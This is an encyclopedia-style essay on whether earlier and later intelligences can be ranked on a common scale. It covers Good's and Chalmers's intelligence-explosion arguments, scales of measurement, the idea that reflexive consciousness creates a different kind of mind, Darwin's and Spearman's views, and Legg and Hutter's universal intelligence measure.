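# Discontinuous Jumps in Capability and Whether Earlier and Later Intelligences Can Be Compared

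## What it means to say that one intelligence exceeds another

Psychologists, animal researchers, philosophers and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) all compare very different minds. Most people accept that a human is more intelligent than a mouse, and many researchers expect future AI systems to exceed humans in a similar way. Anyone who holds both views places all three on a common scale, meaning a single ordering of every system being compared.

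Writers disagree about whether all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. Some hold that they can and that capabilities rise smoothly along it. Others think that when a mind gains a new capacity, especially consciousness of its own thinking, it becomes a different kind of intelligence that nobody can rank against earlier ones. Some deny that any overall ranking exists, with or without a sudden change, and others believe in a single threshold that humans have already crossed. They disagree partly because "more intelligent", "discontinuity" and "not comparable" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plausible on one meaning can be false on another.

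### The intelligence explosion

One well-known argument about machines depends heavily on comparing intelligences. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

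In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt this as a formal argument with three levels. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate halt prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

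Chalmers uses Good's idea in the last step of his argument. He labels the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series produces such a successor, intelligence rises by at least δ at each step and eventually passes the level of AI++.

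Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis to argue that each system could design a successor better than itself by a similar proportion. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He supports it by noting that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small compared with differences between minds in general, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The obvious worry is diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on by halves, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

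The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a version of this objection, arguing that ever-smaller increases approach a limit. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the definition of δ already excludes shrinking steps. That is correct, but the argument must still show that each generation achieves a full δ. Chalmers also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, so a "teaching explosion" must follow. He finds it far from clear that anyone could train a superteacher or that proportionality holds for teaching. He regrets that none of the commentators on his 2010 article focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspects that the whole argument may depend on it.

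Proportionality assumes that one can compare intelligence between systems. Chalmers states this assumption openly, and without it the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense. The same goes for Good's "better machines". Each machine has to exceed the one before it in the same sense that the first exceeds its human designers.

### Jumps, changes of rate and new mechanisms

People who expect a break somewhere along such a series often call it a discontinuity, and they use the word for three different events.

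A jump is a sudden change in the level of a measured ability. The research group AI Impacts devised a way to measure the size of jumps in technology, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the development is a 95-year discontinuity. The group counts anything above ten years as substantial and anything above a hundred as large.

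A change of rate is a lasting change in how fast the ability improves. If the same technology had gone from improving by two units a year to four, no single reading would have looked odd, but fifty years later it would stand 100 units above the old trend. When progress seems to have entered a faster mode, the researchers at AI Impacts start a new trend and stop counting each new point as a surprise.

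A new mechanism is a way of producing intelligent behaviour that earlier systems lacked entirely, whether or not any measured score changes. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903, for example, was a new mechanism for transport, but it flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the pace of a fast ocean liner, and could not have crossed an ocean. Aircraft did not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping at about four times the speed of the liners. A jump can also happen without a new mechanism. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran on familiar sail and steam. It did not start a faster trend in ship size, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

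Calling a change a jump also requires a common scale, at least for the ability in question. To say that a development was worth 95 years of progress, we have to measure the ability before and after it in the same units. So a writer who holds that a new kind of mind cannot be ranked against the old one cannot cite a jump in general intelligence as proof. That writer needs evidence of a new mechanism and a reason why the mechanism makes the two minds impossible to compare.

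### Order, differences and ratios

How much we can conclude from a comparison depends on the kind of scale it uses. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

An ordinal scale records only order. The classic example is mineral hardness, where a mineral that scratches another ranks above it. Any numbers that preserve the order will do, so the hardness numbers could all be squared or cubed without losing information. An interval scale also records differences. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the same readings are 50, 68 and 86. But the conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so it is meaningless on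 either scale to call one day twice as warm as another. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and only the unit is arbitrary, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Stevens wrote that psychologists assess intelligence, among other attributes, on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". Statisticians have disputed how much his scheme should govern data analysis, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to it as a guide for statistical software. His scheme still works well for checking what a sentence about intelligence presupposes.

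Chalmers's levels of machine intelligence require different kinds of measurement. AI+ is any AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so defining it only requires ranking intelligences. AI++ requires measuring differences in intelligence, because its definition compares the distance from human to machine with the distance from mouse to human. The fixed step δ also requires measuring differences, while describing a gain as 10% requires measuring ratios.

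An order alone cannot establish that each generation exceeds the last by at least a fixed δ. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130. Each exceeds the last by 10, so the condition on δ holds. If we replace every score with its natural logarithm, the machines and their order stay the same, but the steps become about 0.095, 0.087 and 0.080. If the original scores keep rising by 10, these steps shrink towards zero, and no fixed δ fits the series. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails. His remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. People have intuitions about who is cleverer than whom, but it is much less clear that their intuitions about the size of the gap between a mouse and a human, if they have any, are precise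 enough to choose between a score and its logarithm.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. It assumes a single capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that greater G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If so, G will explode, and any capacity that rises with G will rise too. If each generation multiplies G by 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. This argument doesn't require general intelligence, but it still requires G to be a positive number with meaningful ratios and to measure the same capacity from the first generation to the last.

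An attribute that we can only rank today may later become measurable in units. Scratch tests rank minerals by hardness, while the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods measure hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. The type of scale depends partly on the method of measurement, and a better method might provide a unit for intelligence.

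### When even the order is missing

Hardness ranks minerals in a single order, but intelligence involves many tasks. The simplest way to rank systems across many tasks is by dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Three imaginary systems, A, B and C, and two tasks are enough to show the extent to which dominance can rank systems.

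| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

B dominates A, so B comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since C is better at the first task and B at the second, so their ranking depends on the weights. Equal weights favour B, but C leads once the first task carries more than two-thirds of the weight. Equal weights are not neutral either. If the scores on the first task are merely ordinal, squaring them loses no information, but equal weights then favour C, which averages 18.5 to B's 10.5.

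The small improvement argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, counts against calling B and C equally intelligent. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. Similarly, if B's scores rise to 4.1 and 5.1, the new system dominates the old B but still neither dominates C nor is dominated by it. Two systems are incomparable when neither is more intelligent than the other and they are not equal.

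Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases. One view is that "more intelligent" is vague, like "bald", so it is indeterminate whether B is more intelligent than C, less intelligent, or equally intelligent. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", and gives the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers also think a comparison holds only with respect to some stated consideration. B and C have a definite order with respect to task 1, but the difficulty arises when they are compared on intelligence overall.

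Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids this problem because a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity is ahead under any weighting. But the definition covers only the first step, from humans to that machine. If each later generation is judged against its maker using whichever weighting favors it, then replacing B with C and replacing C with B both count as progress, under different weights. A series of machines could therefore cycle through the same designs forever, with every generation counted as a gain.

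One real mind seldom strictly dominates another. Humans do not dominate even rodents. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Ben Vermaercke and colleagues in which rats did better than people at sorting new examples into categories that no simple rule defined, apparently because the people looked too hard for a rule. One task of this kind gives little reason to doubt that humans are more intelligent than rats, but it does mean that this belief rests on a judgement about which tasks matter and how much. Almost everyone makes the same judgement about humans and rats. People would find it harder to agree about a human and a machine that each lead on thousands of tasks.

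### Three meanings of "not comparable"

The most radical version of the claim that two levels of intelligence are not comparable is that there is no order between them. If this were true of humans and some future machine, it would be false that the machine was more intelligent than humans and also false that it was less intelligent.

A weaker claim is that intelligences can be ranked but not measured in a common unit. Suppose someone ranks every system that is aware of its own thoughts above every system that is not, and uses test scores only to rank systems within each group. Every system has a place in this ranking, but a series of unaware systems whose scores rise in equal steps (10, 20, 30 and so on) will never reach the lowest aware system, however many steps there are.

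*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) examines the mathematics of such rankings. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: a sequence that rises by at least some fixed amount at each step will eventually pass any given number. Some ordered structures lack this property. For example, an algorithm whose running time grows as n³ is significantly slower than one whose running time grows as n², n⁴ is significantly slower again, and so on without end, but a running time of 2ⁿ eventually outgrows all of them. (It overtakes n¹⁰ for good at n = 59.) Alexander proves that real numbers cannot accurately measure such a structure. If every significant step added at least a fixed amount to the score, the scores in the sequence would eventually pass the score of the item that should rank above them all. Numerical scores can preserve the order only if the steps between them keep shrinking, and the scores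 then level off even though the systems being scored keep improving significantly.

Alexander thinks it plausible that artificial general intelligences could form such a structure, with an endless series of ever more intelligent systems all falling short of one further system. This is a conjecture; the proved examples come from mathematics and computing. Chalmers notes that someone could deny that any number of increases by δ adds up to the difference between AI+ and AI++. He avoids this objection by stipulating that δ is a ratio and that AI++ is a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. The stipulation assumes that real numbers measure intelligence accurately, which Alexander's result would rule out if his conjecture were true.

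Selmer Bringsjord, a sceptic among Chalmers's commentators, divided minds by the class of problems they can compute and argued that no machine of one class could create a machine of a higher one. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class. If so, most of what people call differences in intelligence would fall within a single class, and a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein without leaving it.

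In its mildest sense, "not comparable" means only that the gap is very large, and both sides can still be measured in the same unit. For example, for about a thousand years explosives ranged from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and then the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 times. They used a new mechanism, but their power could still be measured in TNT. Chalmers intends the distance from mouse to human to be a gap of this sort, which enough steps of δ will cross.

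If a thousand or even a million equal improvements fall short of a higher level of intelligence, the gap may be very large, or the two levels may have no common unit of measurement. We can't tell which from the shortfall alone. If further improvements do reach the higher level, that refutes the claim that there is no common unit. Until then, anyone who makes that claim has to explain what the higher level consists of and why more of the lower capacity would never produce it.

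## The view that reflexive consciousness makes a different kind of intelligence

Reflexive consciousness, the awareness of one's own thoughts as thoughts, is the best-known candidate for a level of intelligence that more of the lower level would never produce. People often describe it as knowing that one knows. A dog that hears a familiar engine knows that its owner is home, but a person can also notice that they believe this, wonder whether a neighbour drives the same model, and change their mind. Some thinkers hold that a mind able to do this is different in kind from a dog's, which easily leads to the claim that nobody can rank the two.

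The argument has four steps:

1. A capacity appears, reflexive consciousness, that earlier minds had in no degree.
2. It reorganises every other ability, so that even perceiving and wanting become something different in a mind that has it.
3. To compare two minds by degree, we need something that both have in some degree.
4. So no ranking by intelligence can include both the minds that have the capacity and the minds that lack it.

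This argument is a reconstruction, since no published text seems to set out all four steps together. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), argued for the first step and much of the second. The philosopher Matthew Boyle, in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), worked out a version of the second for perception and desire. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), described a further break that future machines might cross. None of them drew the argument's conclusion. Boyle was writing about how to explain human minds, not how to rank them, while Teilhard and Shanahan each ranked the minds after the break he described above those before it.

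### A break on a rising line

Teilhard de Chardin defines reflection as the power of a consciousness to turn in on itself and take itself as an object. In his view, abstraction, logic, mathematics, art, the reckoning of space and time, anxiety and dreams of love all follow from it. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he adds foresight, freedom of choice and the ability to plan. On his account, an animal knows things but cannot know that it knows them. He therefore holds that humans differ from animals by "a change of nature, resulting from a change of state", rather than by degree.

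He explained what he meant by a change of state with two comparisons. The first is water that continues to be heated after it reaches its boiling point. Its temperature stays constant while it turns to vapour and expands violently, and at ordinary pressure a litre of water becomes more than 1,600 litres of steam. The second is a cone sliced from the base towards the tip. The slices shrink steadily until one more tiny step leaves a point, which has no surface.

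Boiling and the narrowing of a cone to its tip are different kinds of change. When water boils, its volume jumps. The area of a cone's slices shrinks smoothly to zero, and only the kind of figure changes at the end, from a circle to a point. A slice one millimetre from the tip has a hundredth of the area of a slice one centimetre away. Measurement is still possible after either change. Water and steam, for example, share scales of temperature, mass and volume. These comparisons therefore don't by themselves show that minds on two sides of a threshold are incomparable.

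Teilhard held that thought appeared suddenly within a gradual process, which he called "discontinuity in continuity". In his history of life, a "psychical temperature" had been rising for more than 500 million years as nervous systems grew more complicated. In the primates it came close to boiling, and a small further rise produced thought, with almost no change in the body. He also ranked minds that had not crossed this threshold, calling a dog's mind "positively superior" to that of a mole or a fish. He pictured instincts spreading out like the ribs of a fan, with the higher forms along each rib having a wider range of choice and a better-defined centre of coordination.

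In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin proposed using the degree of consciousness that living things have reached as a common axis for estimating both the direction and the speed of evolution. Measuring speed requires measuring differences in consciousness, which takes at least an interval scale, and he offered no unit.

Teilhard also understood why biologists were reluctant to rank animals. They had once been able to treat instinct as a single quantity, like temperature, that ran from zero to human thought. By 1947 the variety of living forms had made that hard to believe, and he wrote that there are as many "wavelengths of consciousness" as there are living forms. He conceded that no single line runs through them unless we decide to give reflective consciousness a unique value. He thought there were good reasons to do so,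 chiefly that one lineage had crossed into reflection and its members had then spread over the whole planet. But he described each of his main propositions as an intuition, "that is to say, a kind of choice".

This amounts to a choice of weights. If reflection takes all the weight, every animal without it scores zero, and the dog no longer ranks above the mole. To keep both rankings, Teilhard has to rank minds first by whether they reflect and then, among those that do not, by something else, such as range of choice. This ordering has no common unit, and his remark that consciousness took "an infinite leap forward" suggests that he saw it that way. But in his history of life, the level of consciousness rises steadily behind a barrier until it spills over, so more of the same rise produces reflection. If that is how it happened, enough ordinary steps will cross the gap between ape and human.

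### Whether earlier minds had none of it

Teilhard was "quite certain" that animals do not know that they know. He reasoned that if they did, they would long ago have multiplied their inventions, and we could not have missed it.

Two of his own claims weaken this inference. He supposed that reflection, when it first arose, may have been as invisible from the outside as it is in a newborn child. If the first reflective humans gave no outward sign of it, the lack of a sign in apes proves little. He also traced human inventiveness partly to the body. In his account, walking on two legs freed the hands to take over grasping from the jaws. The jaw muscles then loosened their grip on the skull, which let the brain grow, and the eyes moved closer together and could focus on what the hands were holding. A dolphin that knew that it knew would still have no hands, so dolphins' lack of inventions may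 be due to their bodies rather than to an inability to reflect.

Experiments on metacognition, which test whether animals monitor what they know, provide better evidence. So does the work of the comparative psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, who argue on other grounds for a break between human and animal reasoning.

Teilhard's second argument doesn't depend on observing animals. With a growing child, we can avoid saying when thought begins because all the stages belong to one individual. In a line of descent, each stage is a different creature, and he held that each creature either has crossed the threshold of reflection or has not. He concluded that reflection was "a mutation from zero to everything" and must have appeared between one individual and the next.

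If earlier creatures had no reflection at all, then some creature was the first to have any, but it may have had very little. It might have noticed that it was unsure of one kind of thing, such as where it had left food, without being able to examine its beliefs in general or ask why it held them. So the first step of his argument can be true even if reflection grew gradually after it appeared.

### What reflection does to other abilities

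A wholly new capacity might leave the older ones unchanged. Boyle calls theories on which rational thought does this additive. An additive theory first explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reflection on reasons, then adds rational thought as a further capacity that monitors and regulates the rest. On this view, a person and a dog see an approaching bus in the same way, but the person can also think about what they see.

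Boyle raises two difficulties for additive theories, both modelled on old problems for Descartes's division between mind and body. The first is the problem of interaction. If perception and desire are what they are independently of reason, it is hard to explain how reason engages with them so that seeing the bus gives a person a reason to step back, rather than merely causing them to. The second is the problem of unity. An additive theorist pictures a rational subject who oversees an animal's perceptions and desires, and has to explain why that subject is entitled to call the animal "I" rather than "it".

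Boyle's alternative is a transformative theory, on which reason changes what perceiving and desiring are in an animal that has it. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, finds the additive picture even in research on the body's role in thought, where writers tend to treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of skilled interaction with the environment.

If Boyle is right, the second step of the argument has serious support. But it is hard to accept both that step and the third. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk given at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that transformative theorists conflate two things a rational creature does with perception: gaining knowledge from it and reflecting on it. Once we separate them, the talk claims, we should conclude that if other animals do not perceive in precisely our sense, they do not perceive at all. This would mean that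 if a hawk does not perceive in our sense, it doesn't see the mouse it catches, which few people will believe.

A transformative theorist can answer that perceiving comes in two forms, one found in rational animals and one in other animals, and that both are genuine perceiving. That seems a reasonable answer to the objection about the hawk, but it defeats the argument against ranking the two kinds of mind, because it means they have something in common. Hawks see small objects at a distance better than people do, and we can understand that comparison without a theory of reason.

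We can still compare an ability's results after a complete change in how it works. The aircraft of 1919 shared almost no machinery with an ocean liner, but people could compare how long each took to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, a pigeon and a person can both sort coloured discs, and we can compare how many each puts in the wrong pile, even though their mental processes may be different in nature.

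Reflection may also not account for all of the reorganisation. Teilhard's most striking example is inheritance. He argued that humans now pass on most of what matters through teaching, tools, laws and libraries, and no longer mainly through the reproductive cells, because no set of chromosomes could store so much. Yet he granted that some animals had begun to do this long before. A baboon born in captivity blunders about when freed because it missed its education, while a young otter knows what to do the first time it is in water. If baboons already depend on teaching, the change began without reflection, and reflection extended it.

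### Comparing some with none

The third step confuses two kinds of comparison. A person with five pounds has more money than a person with none, but we can't say how many times as much, because that would mean dividing by zero. So both sides need to have some of a thing for us to compare them by ratio, but not for us to say which has more.

A wholly new ability does not by itself make two minds incomparable. Suppose an older system scores 2 and 3 on two tasks and 0 on a third, which it cannot do at all. A newer system matches it on the first two tasks and scores 5 on the third. The newer system dominates the older one because it is better at the third task and no worse at the others, so it comes out ahead on any weighting that gives the third task any weight. Incomparability requires something more, and there are two main possibilities.

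| Case | Older system | Newer system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability, nothing lost | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 3, 5 | Newer system dominates |
| New ability, some old skill lost | 2, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 5 | Neither dominates, and the order depends on the weights |
| No shared tasks | 2, 3, – | –, –, 5 | No task on which to compare them |

When the newer system gets worse at the first task, it no longer dominates the older one. It still leads overall unless the first task has more than five times the weight of the third, but someone could defend such a weighting. Real minds do seem to show this kind of loss. The people who did worse than rats at sorting examples apparently went wrong by looking for a rule, as reflective creatures tend to do.

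But the lost skill prevents the newer system from dominating the older one here, whether or not the third ability is new. Neither system would dominate the other even if the older one had scored 1 on the third task instead of 0. Two systems with exactly the same abilities can each outscore the other on some task, so a defender who relies on losses has an argument for incomparability in general, but not one specific to reflexive consciousness.

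The last row differs from the others because two minds with no task in common could not be compared task by task. Real pairs like this are hard to find. Moles and humans both find their way around, learn which sounds mean danger and remember where food is. Humans and AI systems share thousands of tasks, many of which people designed for humans. The only way to eliminate these shared tasks is to count remembering with reflection and remembering without it as different tasks, even when both creatures find the same buried food. But then it would also be meaningless to say that a squirrel remembers more hiding places than a toddler does, which is an ordinary thing to find out.

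### In what respect?

A defender can object that the mole should not be given a zero. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who proposed that some things are on a par, provides both the most useful way to state this objection and the means to answer it.

Chang holds that we always compare things in some respect. Saying that one holiday was better than another is incomplete until we know whether we mean cheaper, more restful or better for the children. Chang also distinguishes two ways a comparison can fail. The respect may apply to both things without any relation holding between them, or it may not apply to one of them at all, as weight does not apply to the number nine. It would be a mistake to record the number's weight as zero and conclude that a brick is heavier.

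Perhaps a mole cannot be rated for reflection at all, even at zero, just as the number nine cannot be rated for weight. This is not obviously right, since a mole has a mind, while a number has no body. The bigger problem is that this would only rule out comparing the mole with other creatures in reflection. If intelligence also includes memory, learning and problem-solving, we can still compare them on those abilities.

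Teilhard sometimes wrote as though intelligence were simply reflection. He said that a being is intelligent in the strict sense because it is reflective, and that only humans are intelligent. On that definition, either humans and moles cannot be compared in intelligence, or every mole scores zero and every human scores more. But this conclusion comes from the definition, not from facts about minds. Someone who wants to know which of two systems is better at designing machines can still compare them on that ability, whether or not others call it intelligence.

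Another of Chang's arguments applies directly to the conclusion in the fourth step. Mozart was more creative than some thoroughly bad painter. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from the bad painter to Michelangelo. Chang claims that a tiny improvement in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal.

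We can build the same chain with a human in Mozart's place. Almost everyone agrees that a human is more intelligent than a flatworm. Starting from the flatworm, we make very small improvements in memory, learning and so on until we reach a chimpanzee. Someone who holds that humans and chimpanzees are incomparable must either deny that humans are more intelligent than flatworms or find a step at which a slightly cleverer animal stopped being comparable with humans.

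The argument has a weakness familiar from the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Comparability might fade just as gradually, with no single step at which it ends. Still, the chain counts against this particular view, because the reason it gives for incomparability applies equally to flatworms, which also lack reflexive consciousness. If that lack is enough to prevent a ranking, it should prevent the easy ranking as well as the hard one.

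### When two minds would mark the same answer differently

The defender's best reply starts from the fact that reflective creatures wrote the list of tasks. The mole gets a zero for mathematics only because humans invented mathematics, and no earlier list could have included it. In the same way, humans cannot now list what a further kind of mind would add. We will compare ourselves with such a mind in the respects we know about, and may leave out the ones that matter most.

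As it stands, the reply is about what humans can know. An ability we haven't thought of is still a gain, and the mind that has it may still dominate ours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred to avoid distortion. Chalmers answers that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so a machine that goes far beyond us on it will matter a great deal. The two minds would be truly incomparable only if they disagreed about what counts as doing well at the same task.

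Shanahan's stages of mind come close to providing an example. A non-reflective creature, such as an infant and perhaps every non-human animal, can't tell how things seem from how they are. A pre-reflective creature can make this distinction, and it forms hypotheses, gathers evidence and knows that it can be mistaken. A reflective creature also has the thought Descartes made famous, that everything it experiences might be an illusion and that it can be certain only of its own thinking. Shanahan argues that this leads it to see itself as a subject cut off from the world, and that it gets stuck on questions such as what consciousness is and whether a person would survive being copied into a computer.

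On this account, the move from pre-reflective to reflective involves no new capacity. A pre-reflective person can already have Descartes's thought, but may never have it, or may have it while watching *The Matrix*. The bigger change is to what Shanahan calls the post-reflective condition, which he finds hinted at in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and in Buddhist philosophy. A post-reflective mind has worked through the metaphysical questions and no longer feels that they have answers. It no longer sees a deep divide between itself and the world, and questions about its own survival lose their importance.

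Shanahan thinks evolution has made this condition nearly impossible for humans, because we evolved to protect a single, lasting self. Machines need not have that history. He adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that often split in two or merge, each time passing on as much of their mental lives as possible. In Shanahan's version, they have enough time between these events to complete a train of thought, so they could do science and wonder whether they were deceived. But with such short biographies, they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self, and where Descartes concluded "I think", they might conclude only that there is thought. A society of AI systems could live like this, because software is easy to copy and merge.

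Suppose we ask a reflective philosopher and a post-reflective machine whether a person survives being copied into a computer. The philosopher gives a long argument. The machine thinks about the question for some time and declines to take a position. The philosopher will count this as a failure, much as Bertrand Russell complained that the later Wittgenstein seemed to have "grown tired of serious thinking". The machine will regard the long argument as a symptom of confusion. Changing the weights will not help, because the two sides score the same performance differently. An outsider would also have trouble, because the machine's silence looks the same as that of someone who never considered the question.

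Reflexive consciousness is the most promising ground for the claim of incomparability, but it supports only part of that claim. The case may reflect Shanahan's philosophy more than the nature of advanced minds. Chalmers notes that these superior beings hold the views Shanahan likes best, and jokes that he might as well predict that far more intelligent machines will be dualists like him. He thinks they would more likely have insights nobody has anticipated.

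Shanahan also treats the stages as rankable, although he plays down any single scale of intelligence. He reserves the term AI+ for systems that nobody could build just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous, so a break between human-level AI and AI+ is part of the definition. Yet he describes an AI with a "strictly superior" design as "another kind of being altogether", so in his view a mind can be both different in kind and better. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the stages form the only path through the space of possible minds, which would put them in a fixed order.

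He also says that the transitions between stages don't happen at particular levels of intelligence. A machine of human ability might become post-reflective, and one far more intelligent than us might always remain reflective. If so, we can infer little about how well a system designs circuits or proves theorems from its having entered a new stage. Reflective and post-reflective systems would also have no reason to disagree about how to score such tasks. Two engineers, one reflective and one post-reflective, could hold opposite views about the self and still agree about which of their bridges can carry more weight.

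## The view that capability rises along one common scale

People who believe in a common scale compare all minds by their performance, just as two engineers who disagree about the self can agree about a bridge by judging what it does. They expect any new capacity, however strange, to turn out to be more of something that earlier minds already had.

### Darwin and differences of degree

Charles Darwin gave the classic statement of this view in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the human mind is far ahead of any other animal's, but called the difference "one of degree and not of kind". To show how large the difference is, he imagined an ape fairly assessing its own abilities. The ape could point to its raids on gardens and its use of stones to crack nuts, but would have to admit that it had never thought of shaping a stone into a tool, let alone of solving a mathematical problem.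 Darwin nevertheless found at least the beginnings of memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason in other animals. He also thought that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the one between an ape and a human, and that countless gradations filled that wider gap.

Darwin also answered the claim that reflection sets humans apart. He suggested that if self-consciousness and abstraction are unique to humans, they may be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which come mainly from the long use of a developed language. On this account, a mind with enough memory, attention and language becomes aware of its own thoughts as a by-product.

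Even if Darwin is right that the mental differences between humans and other animals are differences of degree, it doesn't follow that they all fall on one common scale. Memory, curiosity and imitation each have their own scale, and one animal may remember better while another imitates better. We can rank animals in a single order without choosing how to weight these abilities only if the abilities rise and fall together.

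### Spearman's general factor

Schoolchildren who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman found in *General Intelligence* (1904). He collected boys' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school, obtained a ranking of their musical talent, and tested how finely they could tell two notes apart. Every pair of these abilities correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for musical talent and telling notes apart, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

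A general factor is a statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. If two tests share nothing except this factor, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with the factor. Tests that correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.8 will correlate with each other at 0.72. So if classics correlates more strongly than French with one other subject, it should do so with all of them, and by the same ratio. In Spearman's table, classics has the higher correlation with every other subject, by ratios of 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for telling notes apart and 1.11 for music. The order fits a single factor, and the ratios are close but not equal.

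Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", wording that allows for one cause or several. He wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted this law, and he left the nature of the factor out of the paper. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought of it as a kind of "mental energy", though he had trouble defining it. He also found that the factor did not explain everything the tests had in common. When he compared two Latin tests with two French ones, about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language.

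A general factor describes how scores vary within the group that took the tests. Spearman tested boys from one school, and his result helps explain why a boy who was good at French was usually good at mathematics too, but it can't be used to place a mouse or a machine on the same scale.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any system at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed many definitions of intelligence and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

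Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
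- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

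The measure ranks simple agents much as we would expect. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do nothing useful outside chess, and chess alone counts for little. A basic learner that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation scores higher. But it does badly in a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings none until the ride down. Climbing and then sliding brings more than five times the reward of resting for two turns, but the basic learner considers only the next reward, so it mostly rests. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. The basic learner has no mechanism for looking ahead, yet an agent that has one simply scores higher on the same scale.

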